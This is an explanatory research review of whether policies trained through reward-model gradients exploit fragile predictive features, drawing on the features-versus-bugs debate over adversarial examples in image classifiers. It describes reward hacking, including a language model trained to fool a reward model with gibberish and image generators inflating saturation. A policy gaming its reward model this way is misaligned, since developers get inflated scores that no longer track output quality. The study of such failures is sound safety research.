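# Non-robust predictive features in reward models, and whether policies trained by reward gradients exploit them

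## Reward models, gradients through them, and the question

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text or an image by how much people would like it. Developers train it on records of people choosing between two outputs, then train a second model, the policy (for example, a chatbot or an image generator), to produce outputs that score well. Much of the method's appeal is that scores cost almost nothing, while human judgements are expensive. A well-known failure of the method is reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse.

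One explanation is that a network fitted to a finite, noisy set of choices will give some outputs high scores by mistake, and a policy trained to score well will eventually produce them. Another comes from research on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the tiny image changes that fool a classifier often work by altering patterns that predict the correct label but are invisible to people. Preference data may contain similar patterns. If so, a reward model that learns them is correct by the standard of its training data, and a policy can raise its score by producing more of the pattern without producing anything people like better. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind should reduce errors that come from noise, but it would only reinforce a pattern that really does predict people's choices.

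### Fitting a score to comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a preference comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Two language models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. A person preferred the second answer. The comparison contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for the choice. The second answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and either of those properties would have helped to predict the choice.

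To turn such records into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x) for the score of output x, leaving the prompt implicit. The probability that output x₁ beats output x₂ is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

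For text, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with a head that outputs one number. The head multiplies the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) by a list of weights. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting only those weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the summaries for the two answers being compared. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The regression gives weight to whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones in the data, whether or not it relates to quality.

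### From the score back to the policy

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, too small for a person to notice, that drastically changes a network's output. We can find one for an image reward model by differentiating its score with respect to every pixel. The resulting gradient, ∇r(x), has an entry for each pixel that gives the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. A small change δ alters the score by about δ·∇r(x), so for a given small length, the change that raises the score most points along ∇r(x). Each pixel needs to change only slightly because the effects of many small changes add up.

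The pathwise gradient puts the same array to work in training:

1. Draw random noise ε from a distribution that does not depend on the policy's parameters θ.
2. Feed the noise to the policy, which turns it into an output x = g(ε, θ).
3. Compute the score r(x).
4. Differentiate the score with respect to the output, which gives ∇r(x).
5. Apply the chain rule: multiply ∇r(x) by the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters, ∂x/∂θ. The product is the direction in which to move θ.

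He and Wu (2026) set out the textbook case, a normal distribution, in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*. The policy outputs one number, x = μ + sε, with ε drawn from the standard normal. The gradient of the reward is r′(x) with respect to μ and r′(x)·ε with respect to s. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) do the same with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes it in steps (50 in their experiments). They score the finished image and carry the derivative back through all the steps, or only through the last few.

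The main alternative, the score-function estimator, never differentiates the reward. It multiplies the reward by the derivative of the output's log-probability, so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys both this estimator and the pathwise one. The score-function estimator gets one number per output from the reward model, while the pathwise gradient gets one per pixel. The extra information makes optimisation much faster. On a predictor of aesthetic quality, Clark and colleagues maximised the score more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning methods had.

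Reward gradients are hard to use with text because a policy that writes text picks tokens (words or fragments of words) from a fixed list, and a token can't be changed slightly. He and Wu prove that for common discrete distributions no pathwise estimator is exact for every differentiable function. Language-model training therefore relies on methods that use only the reward model's score, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. As a result, the most direct evidence about policies trained on reward gradients has to come from image generators.

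Attacking a reward model and training a policy through it both involve computing ∇r(x). Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking in such training as a form of adversarial attack, in which the generator moves along directions where small image changes bring large gains in score. The comparison is imperfect. An attacker can set every pixel of a single image freely, whereas training changes images only through parameters shared across all prompts, so the generator may be unable to produce some perturbations. Training also has no built-in limit on how far an image may move. Thousands of small updates can add up to an obvious change, and *GARDO* (2025) mentions extreme saturation and visual noise as typical results of generators exploiting a reward model's flaws. We therefore can't tell from the final image's appearance alone what kind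 of pattern the training exploited.

### Useful, robust and fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from an input to a number. How furry an image looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to anyone. They rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, give each input x a label y of +1 or −1, and write Δ(x) for the set of allowed changes to x. Then:

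- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change, so that E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
- It is useful but non-robust if ρ is clearly above zero and no γ ≥ 0 meets the second condition.

An ordinary classification loss falls whenever the classifier relies on a useful feature, whether or not the feature is robust. On this account, that is why standard training leaves classifiers open to adversarial attack even when nothing has gone wrong.

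The condition simplifies when the feature is linear, f(x) = a·x, and Δ contains every change of length up to b. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the worst change then lowers y·f(x) by the same amount for every input. For Euclidean length that amount is b‖a‖, so the robust usefulness is E[y·f(x)] − b‖a‖. Since f is scaled to have variance 1, ‖a‖ is large exactly when the data vary little along a. A pattern can therefore be faint in every image and predict the label well, even though a tiny change can reverse it.

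Goh also found a problem with the definition. A mix of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one can qualify as useful and non-robust, although the fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this as a limit of their definitions but replied that their experiments with relabelled images rule out such mixtures. The problem is serious for reward models, because a score that predicts human choices and collapses under small changes fits the definition, yet it may be a sound judgement with an error mixed in.

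Reward models learn from pairs, so the definitions need restating. Let y be +1 if people preferred x₁ and −1 if they preferred x₂. A feature is useful if

E[y·(f(x₁) − f(x₂))] > 0

and robustly useful if the mean stays positive after the worst allowed change to both outputs:

E[min over δ₁ in Δ(x₁) and δ₂ in Δ(x₂) of y·(f(x₁ + δ₁) − f(x₂ + δ₂))] > 0

The worst change lowers f on the winner and raises it on the loser, so for a linear feature the penalty doubles to 2b‖a‖. Anything the two outputs share, such as the prompt's topic, cancels out and cannot be useful.

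### Which changes to allow

Whether a feature is fragile depends on Δ, the set of changes considered. For images, researchers mostly accept a limit on the size of the change as a proxy for whether people can see it, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes. There is no such convention for text. Some researchers limit the distance between sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), while others restrict which edits an attack may make. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argued that these differing definitions made methods hard to compare. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks against language models now studies less clearly defined problems than research on small image perturbations did.

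Tests of reward models have the same difficulty. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to test items, including paraphrases by a language model told to keep the meaning completely the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, says the transformations that imitate everyday noise may not preserve meaning perfectly.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) extends the idea of Ilyas and colleagues to pairs of responses. It allows only changes that preserve the substance of the responses and don't alter how a human would rank them. A reward model is unstable on a pair if such a change reverses its ranking. This is a good definition, but applying it takes judgement. One of the paper's changes replaces a few words with synonyms. Another appends a warning to the better answer that it may be harmful or misleading, and an assurance to the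 worse one that it is helpful and safe. In one example, the two answers give different dates for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. A reader who did not know the date might well be swayed by the warning, in which case a reward model that changes its ranking has done roughly what the reader would do.

### Features, cues and bugs

A non-robust predictive feature is a useful feature whose correlation with the label disappears or reverses under a change too small for people to notice or care about. Goh built one from pictures of trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. He split the images into their main linear patterns and found none that was both clearly useful and fragile. He then added up the fragile ones, each with the sign of its correlation with the label, and got a combined feature that was both clearly useful and fragile.

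A visible cue is a useful feature that people can see but do not value for itself. Length is the usual example. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes it as among the most prevalent and best-documented routes to reward hacking, citing work that found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length and other work in which outputs grew longer after PPO. Length is non-robust if Δ allows padding that adds no substance, but about as robust as a feature can be if Δ allows only single-word substitutions. Visibility is the better criterion, since anyone who reads the outputs can spot the padding.

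A bug is a direction that raises one model's score but predicts nothing in the data. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a good candidate. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn a high score while a fixed scrambling of its tokens turned its output into gibberish. A reward model at the top of a public benchmark gave this gibberish an average score of +43.78, compared with +17.48 for answers from GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens. Nonsense generally scores badly, but the training found particular nonsense that scores very well. In a second version of the attack, the average score jumped from about +7 after 1,792 tokens to above +30 by token 2,048. It is hard to think of a pattern in people's choices that could produce such a jump, and strings like these are unlikely to be common in preference data. Confirming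 that this is a bug would still require checking that the token patterns predict nothing in held-out comparisons.

### Three claims to test separately

The idea that reward-gradient training exploits non-robust predictive features bundles together three claims, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

1. Reward models learn non-robust predictive features from preference data. Showing that a score flips under a paraphrase is not enough, since a bug would produce the same flip. The fragile part has to predict choices that the model never trained on.

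2. Policies trained by pathwise gradients inflate those features. Something close to this is a common view. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes policies amplifying traits such as verbosity, deferential formatting and high-contrast image artifacts, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that image generators amplify superficial or spuriously correlated features when the reward model is weak. But the survey's examples are things people can see. The claim about non-robust features needs a measurement of a fragile pattern before and after training, and it could be false even if reward models are full of such patterns, because the generator may be unable to produce them.

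3. Inflating those features accounts for more of the hacking than bugs do. This is a claim about shares, so finding one clear case of each settles nothing. Transfer between reward models is one way to get at it: two models trained independently on similar data should both pick up a pattern that is really there, and have little reason to share an accident of noise, unless they started from the same pretrained network.

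## The image-classifier experiments that separated features from bugs

Before 2019, image-classifier researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by statistical flukes in the training data or by the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. On that view, a perturbation that makes a classifier label a dog as a frog has nothing to do with frogs, and a better-trained classifier would ignore it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a classifier only on adversarial examples whose labels looked wrong, then checking whether it could recognise normal photographs.

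### Training on labels that look wrong

The main version used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes of equal size. It went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal training set.
2. Take a training image of class y and pick a target class t.
3. Change the pixels slightly, following the classifier's gradient, until it outputs t.
4. Store the changed image with the label t. To a person it is still plainly a picture of y.
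5. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new classifier from scratch on the stored images and labels.
6. Test the new classifier on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

The method in step 3 is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image slightly to make t more probable, pulls the image back if the total change exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats the process, in this case 100 times. An attacker would use a similar method to raise a reward model's score. The limit on CIFAR-10 was a Euclidean length of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so a change of that length, spread evenly, moves each value by less than 1% of its range.

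If the perturbation exploits a quirk of the first classifier, the new classifier will learn to associate that quirk with class t. This won't help it classify real photographs, so it should do no better than guessing (10%). If the perturbation instead adds a faint pattern that real members of class t also have, the new classifier can learn the pattern and use it to recognise real photographs of that class.

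Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. They either drew a class at random for each image or used a fixed permutation that moved every class to the next one in the list, so that dogs became frogs and deer became dogs. The fixed permutation is the stricter test. With random targets, an image's visible content gives no information about its label, so the new classifier can learn only from the perturbations. With the fixed permutation, the visible content perfectly predicts the wrong label, since every picture of a dog is labeled "frog". A classifier that learns shapes will fit this training set and then call real dogs frogs, scoring close to zero. To classify a real dog correctly, it has to rely on the faint pattern that the attack added to pictures of deer labeled "dog".

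The new classifiers did much better than guessing on untouched test images, even with the fixed permutation:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups larger photographs of animals into nine classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Its numbers are harder to interpret than those for CIFAR-10, whose classes are balanced, because the dog class pools 118 of the 203 original categories. If the test images follow the same proportions, a classifier that labeled every image a dog would be right more than half the time.

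Two further checks support the interpretation that the perturbations carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the fixed-permutation classifier against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. It matched the shifted label on 16.2% of test images and the true label on 43.7%, so the faint patterns had more influence than the shapes. They then rebuilt the training set using an adversarially trained classifier, which is one trained on perturbed images so that small changes no longer alter its output. Perturbing images against such a classifier should add few fragile patterns. The new classifier matched the shifted label more often than the true one, on 65.5% of test images compared with 5.8%.

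The finding also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the classifiers scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed permutation). The online journal Distill then invited other researchers to comment on the paper. According to the journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the relabelling experiment.

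### Removing the fragile features

If fragile features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on a dataset without them should produce a more robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build such a dataset using an adversarially trained classifier. For each training image, they took a second, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the classifier's last hidden layer matched those of the first. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. In principle, the only useful features left in the new dataset are those the adversarially trained classifier relies on.

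An ordinary classifier trained on this "robustified" set got 85.4% of normal test images right, and 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25. A classifier trained on the normal set got only 4.5% right under the same attacks. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another set the same way from an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained on that set got 87.7% right on normal images and 0.8% under attack.

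Changing only the data made a large difference, but it fell well short of adversarial training, which reached 82.5% under attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap with stronger attacks. When each pixel value could move by 8/255 (about 3% of its range), a classifier trained on a robustified set kept 2.0% accuracy, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most successful attacks at this strength exploited fragile features, which the classifier had apparently relearned from the cleaned images, so bugs left in place by the cleaning could account for only a minority of them. Their explanation is that a network can build a sturdy-looking feature from many fragile ones, so the training data alone do not determine which features it uses.

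### Could the perturbations contain faint visible features?

The new classifier in the relabelling experiment might have learned from robust features. A small perturbation cannot turn a dog's shape into a frog's, but it might make the image slightly greener, and the classifier might learn to associate green with frogs. Colour is a robust feature, so in that case the experiment would not have isolated fragile ones.

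*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's replies to the Distill comments, illustrates the problem with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The labels use the same values, and the attack can move the feature by at most 0.1. With random targets, the feature's average agreement with the label starts at 0, and the attack raises it to 0.1, which is small but enough to learn from. If the experiment swaps the two labels instead, the agreement starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. The feature still strongly indicates the wrong label, so the leak can't help.

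In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested how much robust features leak into the relabelled CIFAR-10 sets. He took the ten features of a linear classifier trained to resist attack, whose robustness he could verify by calculation, and trained a linear model on the relabelled sets using only those features. Its accuracy on the real test set was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with the fixed permutation, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that robust features explain a non-trivial part of the random-target result, and he found no evidence that they explain any of the fixed-permutation result.

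Goh compared the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but 88% matches the restricted ImageNet result, and Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for CIFAR-10. Measured from the 10% expected by guessing, robust features account for at least 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. The share could be higher, since a deep network might extract more than ten linear features can. The random-target experiment is therefore weaker evidence for fragile features than its high accuracies suggest, and the case for them rests mainly on the fixed-permutation experiment.

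*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) followed Goh's suggestion of using deeper features in its study of universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change a classifier's output on many different images. Linear classifiers built on features from adversarially trained networks picked up some of the signal in these patterns, but classifiers built on ordinary networks' features picked up more. Leakage therefore explained some of the signal but not all of it, and the remainder was small. Universal perturbations probably resemble reward-gradient training more closely than single-image perturbations do, because an image generator uses the same parameters for every prompt.

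Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, relabelling five sets of small images with random targets. The new classifier reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on a pneumonia test, where guessing gives 50%. Leakage may have contributed here too, but the margins are wide, and they show that the effect isn't limited to everyday photographs.

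### Is it only copying?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offered a different explanation. The wrong labels come from a trained classifier, so they contain information about that classifier, and a new network might simply be recovering that information. Researchers call this distillation, in which one model learns to behave like another by training on its outputs.

For his main demonstration, which used no perturbations, he trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many errors. He kept the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the real test set. In another demonstration, he labelled pictures of clothing with the output of a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that a dress might have the label "8". A new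 network trained on these pictures and labels scored 91% on digits.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might call a horse a frog because the background is green. A new network trained on that error will associate green backgrounds with frogs, and will then classify some real frogs correctly because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. The second network has therefore learned a useful feature from the first. If the first had relied on coincidences in its training data, the second would have learned those coincidences and done poorly on the test images.

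The reply is convincing on that point, but Wallace's result limits what the relabelling experiment can prove by itself. Networks can also learn from wrong labels using features that are not fragile, such as a green background. Only the small size of the perturbations, together with the fixed permutation, links the result to fragile features in particular. If the copying explanation is right, any set of images that the first classifier labels consistently should pass on some of its ability.

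### Building a perturbation that is only a bug

That prediction fails for a set of images described in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran observed that an ordinary attack probably does two things. To make a classifier label a dog as a plane, it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and it may also add noise that happens to affect that particular classifier. He wanted an attack that added only the noise.

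An ordinary attack on a classifier f looks for a small change to x that minimises

L(f, x, t)

where L is the classifier's loss on image x if t were the right label. Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers f₁, …, f₁₀ on the same data from different random starting weights, and minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The added term rewards changes after which the other ten classifiers still give the correct answer y. A pattern that all the classifiers associate with planes would fool those ten too, so the attack has to avoid it.

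The attack still succeeded almost every time. Nakkiran then measured how often newly trained classifiers, which had not been used to construct the images, assigned them to the target class. He used two kinds of limit. An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value (here 8/255), and an L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (here 2.5).

| Limit | Attack | Fools the attacked classifier | Fools a new classifier |
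|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L∞ | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He also ran the fixed-permutation experiment on both kinds of image. The table below compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. "True labels" is the share of real CIFAR-10 test images that the new classifier labeled correctly, and "shifted labels" is the share that it labeled as the next class in the list.

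| Source | Perturbation | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary, L2 of 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary, L2 of 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | Non-transferring, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran | Non-transferring, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the non-transferring perturbations, the new classifier learned to match shapes with their wrong labels and learned nothing useful about real photographs. Ordinary attacks do contain useful patterns, since accuracy on true labels is well above 10% in each of their rows. But the networks don't always rely on those patterns more than on shapes, which had more influence in the L∞ version.

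In the last two rows, the fixed permutation may have let a strong misleading cue from the shapes mask a weak useful one. Crawford and colleagues removed the misleading cue by repeating the construction with random targets. Training on ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy on the real test set, close to the original result. Training on non-transferring ones gave 11.3%, hardly better than guessing, suggesting that they contained nothing a new network could learn. This is also the best answer to Wallace, because the first classifier labelled the images with non-transferring perturbations as consistently as it labelled the ordinary adversarial ones.

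### Why transfer matters

Ilyas and colleagues had already attributed transfer to fragile features that different networks share. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-permutation set, which they had built by attacking a ResNet-50. Designs that scored higher on real test images after this training were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 when trained normally.

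The correlation comes from a small sample of five designs and might reflect general similarity between networks. Nakkiran's images provide a better test because he deliberately suppressed transfer, and a new network could then no longer learn from them. Engstrom and colleagues added his dataset to their plot of transfer against learning and reported that it fell on the existing trend line.

Crawford and colleagues also tested both kinds of perturbation against the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training their classifier. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the classifier went back to the correct label. The bugs therefore depended more on the exact arrangement of pixels than the features did.

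### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also wanted to show that a classifier can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. He made CIFAR-10-sized images that were all black or all white, added a little random noise to every pixel, and mislabeled 10% of the images. With pixel values of −1 for black and +1 for white, a simple linear rule separates the classes perfectly, even if an attacker can move every pixel by 0.9.

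Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its classification of almost every test image. When he stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. His explanation is that the network first learns the correct boundary, and fitting the mislabelled images afterwards makes its output change very steeply over short distances.

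Engstrom and colleagues called the squares example a neat demonstration of something they had never denied. Preference labels are also noisy, so a reward model that fits them closely could become fragile in the same way, regardless of what else it has learned.

### The objection to the definition

Nakkiran did not use Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature because he considers it vacuous, since it counts any function as a feature. For a robust feature such as an image's average brightness, we can define a second function that equals the brightness on every real photograph but has the opposite sign on slightly altered ones. This is possible because real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements. The second function is exactly as useful as brightness on real data, but a tiny change to the image reverses it, so it qualifies as useful and non-robust.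 The same construction works for any robust feature, so every dataset contains non-robust features under the definition. Whether they matter depends on which functions a given kind of network tends to learn, which the definition does not address.

This objection is more basic than Goh's point about mixtures, and the published reply to Nakkiran does not address it. The difficulty does not arise in some special cases, such as the Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, where the learner can use only a restricted family of functions.

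The objection is weaker against the experiments. A function invented to misbehave just outside the real data would fail the relabelling test, because reversing its output adds nothing that occurs in real photographs of the target class. In effect, the test's working definition is that a perturbation contains a useful feature if a new network can learn from it and then do better on untouched data. This definition depends on the kind of network and how it learns, a limitation that researchers can check by changing the network.

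### How much of an ordinary attack is a bug

Engstrom and colleagues said they had not meant to claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs." They argued that useful fragile features exist and that standard attacks exploit them, so fixing every bug would still leave classifiers vulnerable. Nakkiran agreed that standard attacks find features, but added that bugs are also abundant and that the search method affects which of the two you find. The main question left open by the exchange was what proportion of adversarial examples come from features and what proportion from bugs.

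Crawford and colleagues tried to measure them. For each successful attack on a classifier, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four other networks, identical except for their random starting weights. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means the other networks respond as if the image had changed class, and a value near 0 means the perturbation affects only the network under attack.

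The answer depended heavily on how large a change they allowed. They counted anything below 0.10 as a bug. By that measure, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier were bugs when each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks can apparently exploit bugs with smaller pixel changes than features require, but when the limit is large enough for both, following the gradient mostly produces features.

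The last of these figures, 0.2%, rests on a looser test than Nakkiran's result that only about half of ordinary attacks at 8/255 transfer, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Nakkiran counted a transfer only when a new network predicted the exact target class. Here, an image counts as a "bug" only if it shifts the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal distance between classes. Many images probably lie in between, containing a real pattern that is too weak to fool a new network. Crawford and colleagues say that features and bugs likely form a continuum. The 0.2% is best read as the share of attacks that are almost purely bugs, and it doesn't measure how much of each remaining perturbation is noise.

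They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, affects bugs and fragile features differently. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average length of the change needed to manipulate a real feature stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61. If bugs and fragile features were the same thing, suppressing bugs should also have made the features harder to manipulate.

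### From classes to preferences

The relabelling experiment can be applied to preference data almost directly. An experimenter would take many pairs of images in which people preferred the first, perturb both images until a reward model scores the second higher, and record the second as the winner. They would then train a new reward model on these pairs and test it on unperturbed pairs that people have judged. Because each pair has only two possible outcomes, reversing every choice is a fixed permutation of the labels. Everything people can see in the training images would therefore teach the new model to pick the wrong winner, and accuracy above 50% would have to come from the perturbations.

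Transfer is an easier test to run, but the classifier results support it only under fairly strict conditions. Nakkiran's and Crawford's networks had the same design and training images, and differed only in their random starting weights. Under those conditions, a perturbation that fools one network and none of the others is very likely a bug. Failure to transfer is weaker evidence of a bug when two reward models differ in design or data, because each may have learned real patterns that the other missed. Ilyas and colleagues found that some network designs were much worse than others at learning from the same perturbations.

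PGD's perturbations contained predictive patterns even though its loss had no term for finding them, and Nakkiran had to add a term to remove them. Reward-gradient training has no such term, and it can change images by far more than 8/255. By analogy, we should expect a policy trained this way to amplify useful features, at least at first.

The analogy weakens as the images move away from the training data, because a fragile pattern can stop predicting anything there. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical classifiers on scans altered by blur, noise, compression and contrast changes. On one of the five sets, an ordinary classifier fell from 82.9% to 27.7%, while an adversarially trained one, which relies less on fragile features, fell only from 72.6% to 60.9%. A pattern that predicted people's choices well in the original comparisons might predict nothing about the images that a generator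 produces after thousands of updates. Researchers would therefore have to test the pattern on held-out comparisons from the original data to decide whether the generator exploited a feature or a bug, since the two could look the same on the generator's own outputs.

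## Later tests: other learning methods and overlapping features inside the network

The relabelling experiment showed that small perturbations can contain patterns that help a new network classify real photographs. But every network in the experiment learned by predicting labels, so a pattern they all learn might be a general property of the photographs or might matter only to networks trained that way. Later researchers gave similar images to networks that learn without labels, and others studied how networks store features internally. Both kinds of work suggest that the data alone don't determine which features are fragile.

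### The same images, learned without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the "robustified" image set of Ilyas and colleagues and its counterpart made with an ordinary classifier. In the counterpart, each image changes by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 in pixel values, so a person still sees the original object rather than the one named by the label.

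They trained networks on each set in four ways:

- Supervised learning predicts the label.
- Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other pictures.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a picture.

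Only supervised learning uses labels. To find out what the other networks had learned, Li and colleagues froze them, trained a linear classifier on their internal representations, and tested it on ordinary photographs. Some methods do better than others even on normal data, so they divided each result by the method's own normal accuracy:

relative usefulness = (accuracy after training on the constructed set) / (accuracy after training on ordinary photographs)

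The overall score for a set is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. (The 0.134 should probably be lower, because the paper's table gives 0.074 for contrastive learning.) Supervised learning scored much higher with the same non-robust Tiny-ImageNet images, at 0.645.

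These low scores don't mean that the other methods learned nothing. Contrastive learning scored 0.433 on the non-robust CIFAR-10 set. In another of the paper's experiments, a contrastive network classified about 79% of ordinary images correctly, so 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Li and colleagues also extracted fragile patterns from the three kinds of network that learn without labels, then trained new networks on those patterns. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary images, where random guessing would again score 10%.

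| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method learned most from its own patterns, although contrastive learning did almost as well as masked modelling on the masked model's patterns. So fragile patterns aren't unique to supervised learning, but different methods seem to find different ones.

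### Shortcuts tied to a learning method

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a learning method rather than "real" features. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training data so that a classifier will associate it with a class. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also interprets the result as suggesting that non-robust features may not carry over between learning methods the way robust ones do.

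The backdoor comparison seems too strong. A planted pattern predicts nothing in clean photographs, whereas supervised networks trained on these fragile patterns classify clean photographs well. The comparison between the two image sets is also uneven, because the robust images visibly resemble the class on their label, while the non-robust ones show some other object. Training without labels does not push a network to ignore the object and use a faint pattern on top of it. In masked modelling, for instance, predicting a pattern that barely changes the pixels reduces the loss very little. The low scores show that these methods mostly fail to pick up the patterns, but the patterns could still be predictive.

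Even if only supervised learners use these shortcuts, a reward model could still use them, because it learns from people's recorded choices and is therefore a supervised learner. But reward models usually start from a network pretrained in some other way. If developers train only the final layer, the reward model can use only what pretraining left in the representation, which may include fragile patterns specific to the pretraining method.

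Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when the designs were the same. Part of the gap came from how they built the attacks. An attack using the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the altered image's representation away from the original's, lowered it to 33.2%, and one aimed directly at classification lowered it to 0.8%. For reward models, a difference in pretraining therefore weakens the transfer test, just as a difference in design or data does.

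*Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for cases where non-robust features hurt classifiers even without an attack. It identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained classifiers do better than standard ones. The features can still be useful, because a feature that predicts the label on average can suggest the wrong label on particular images.

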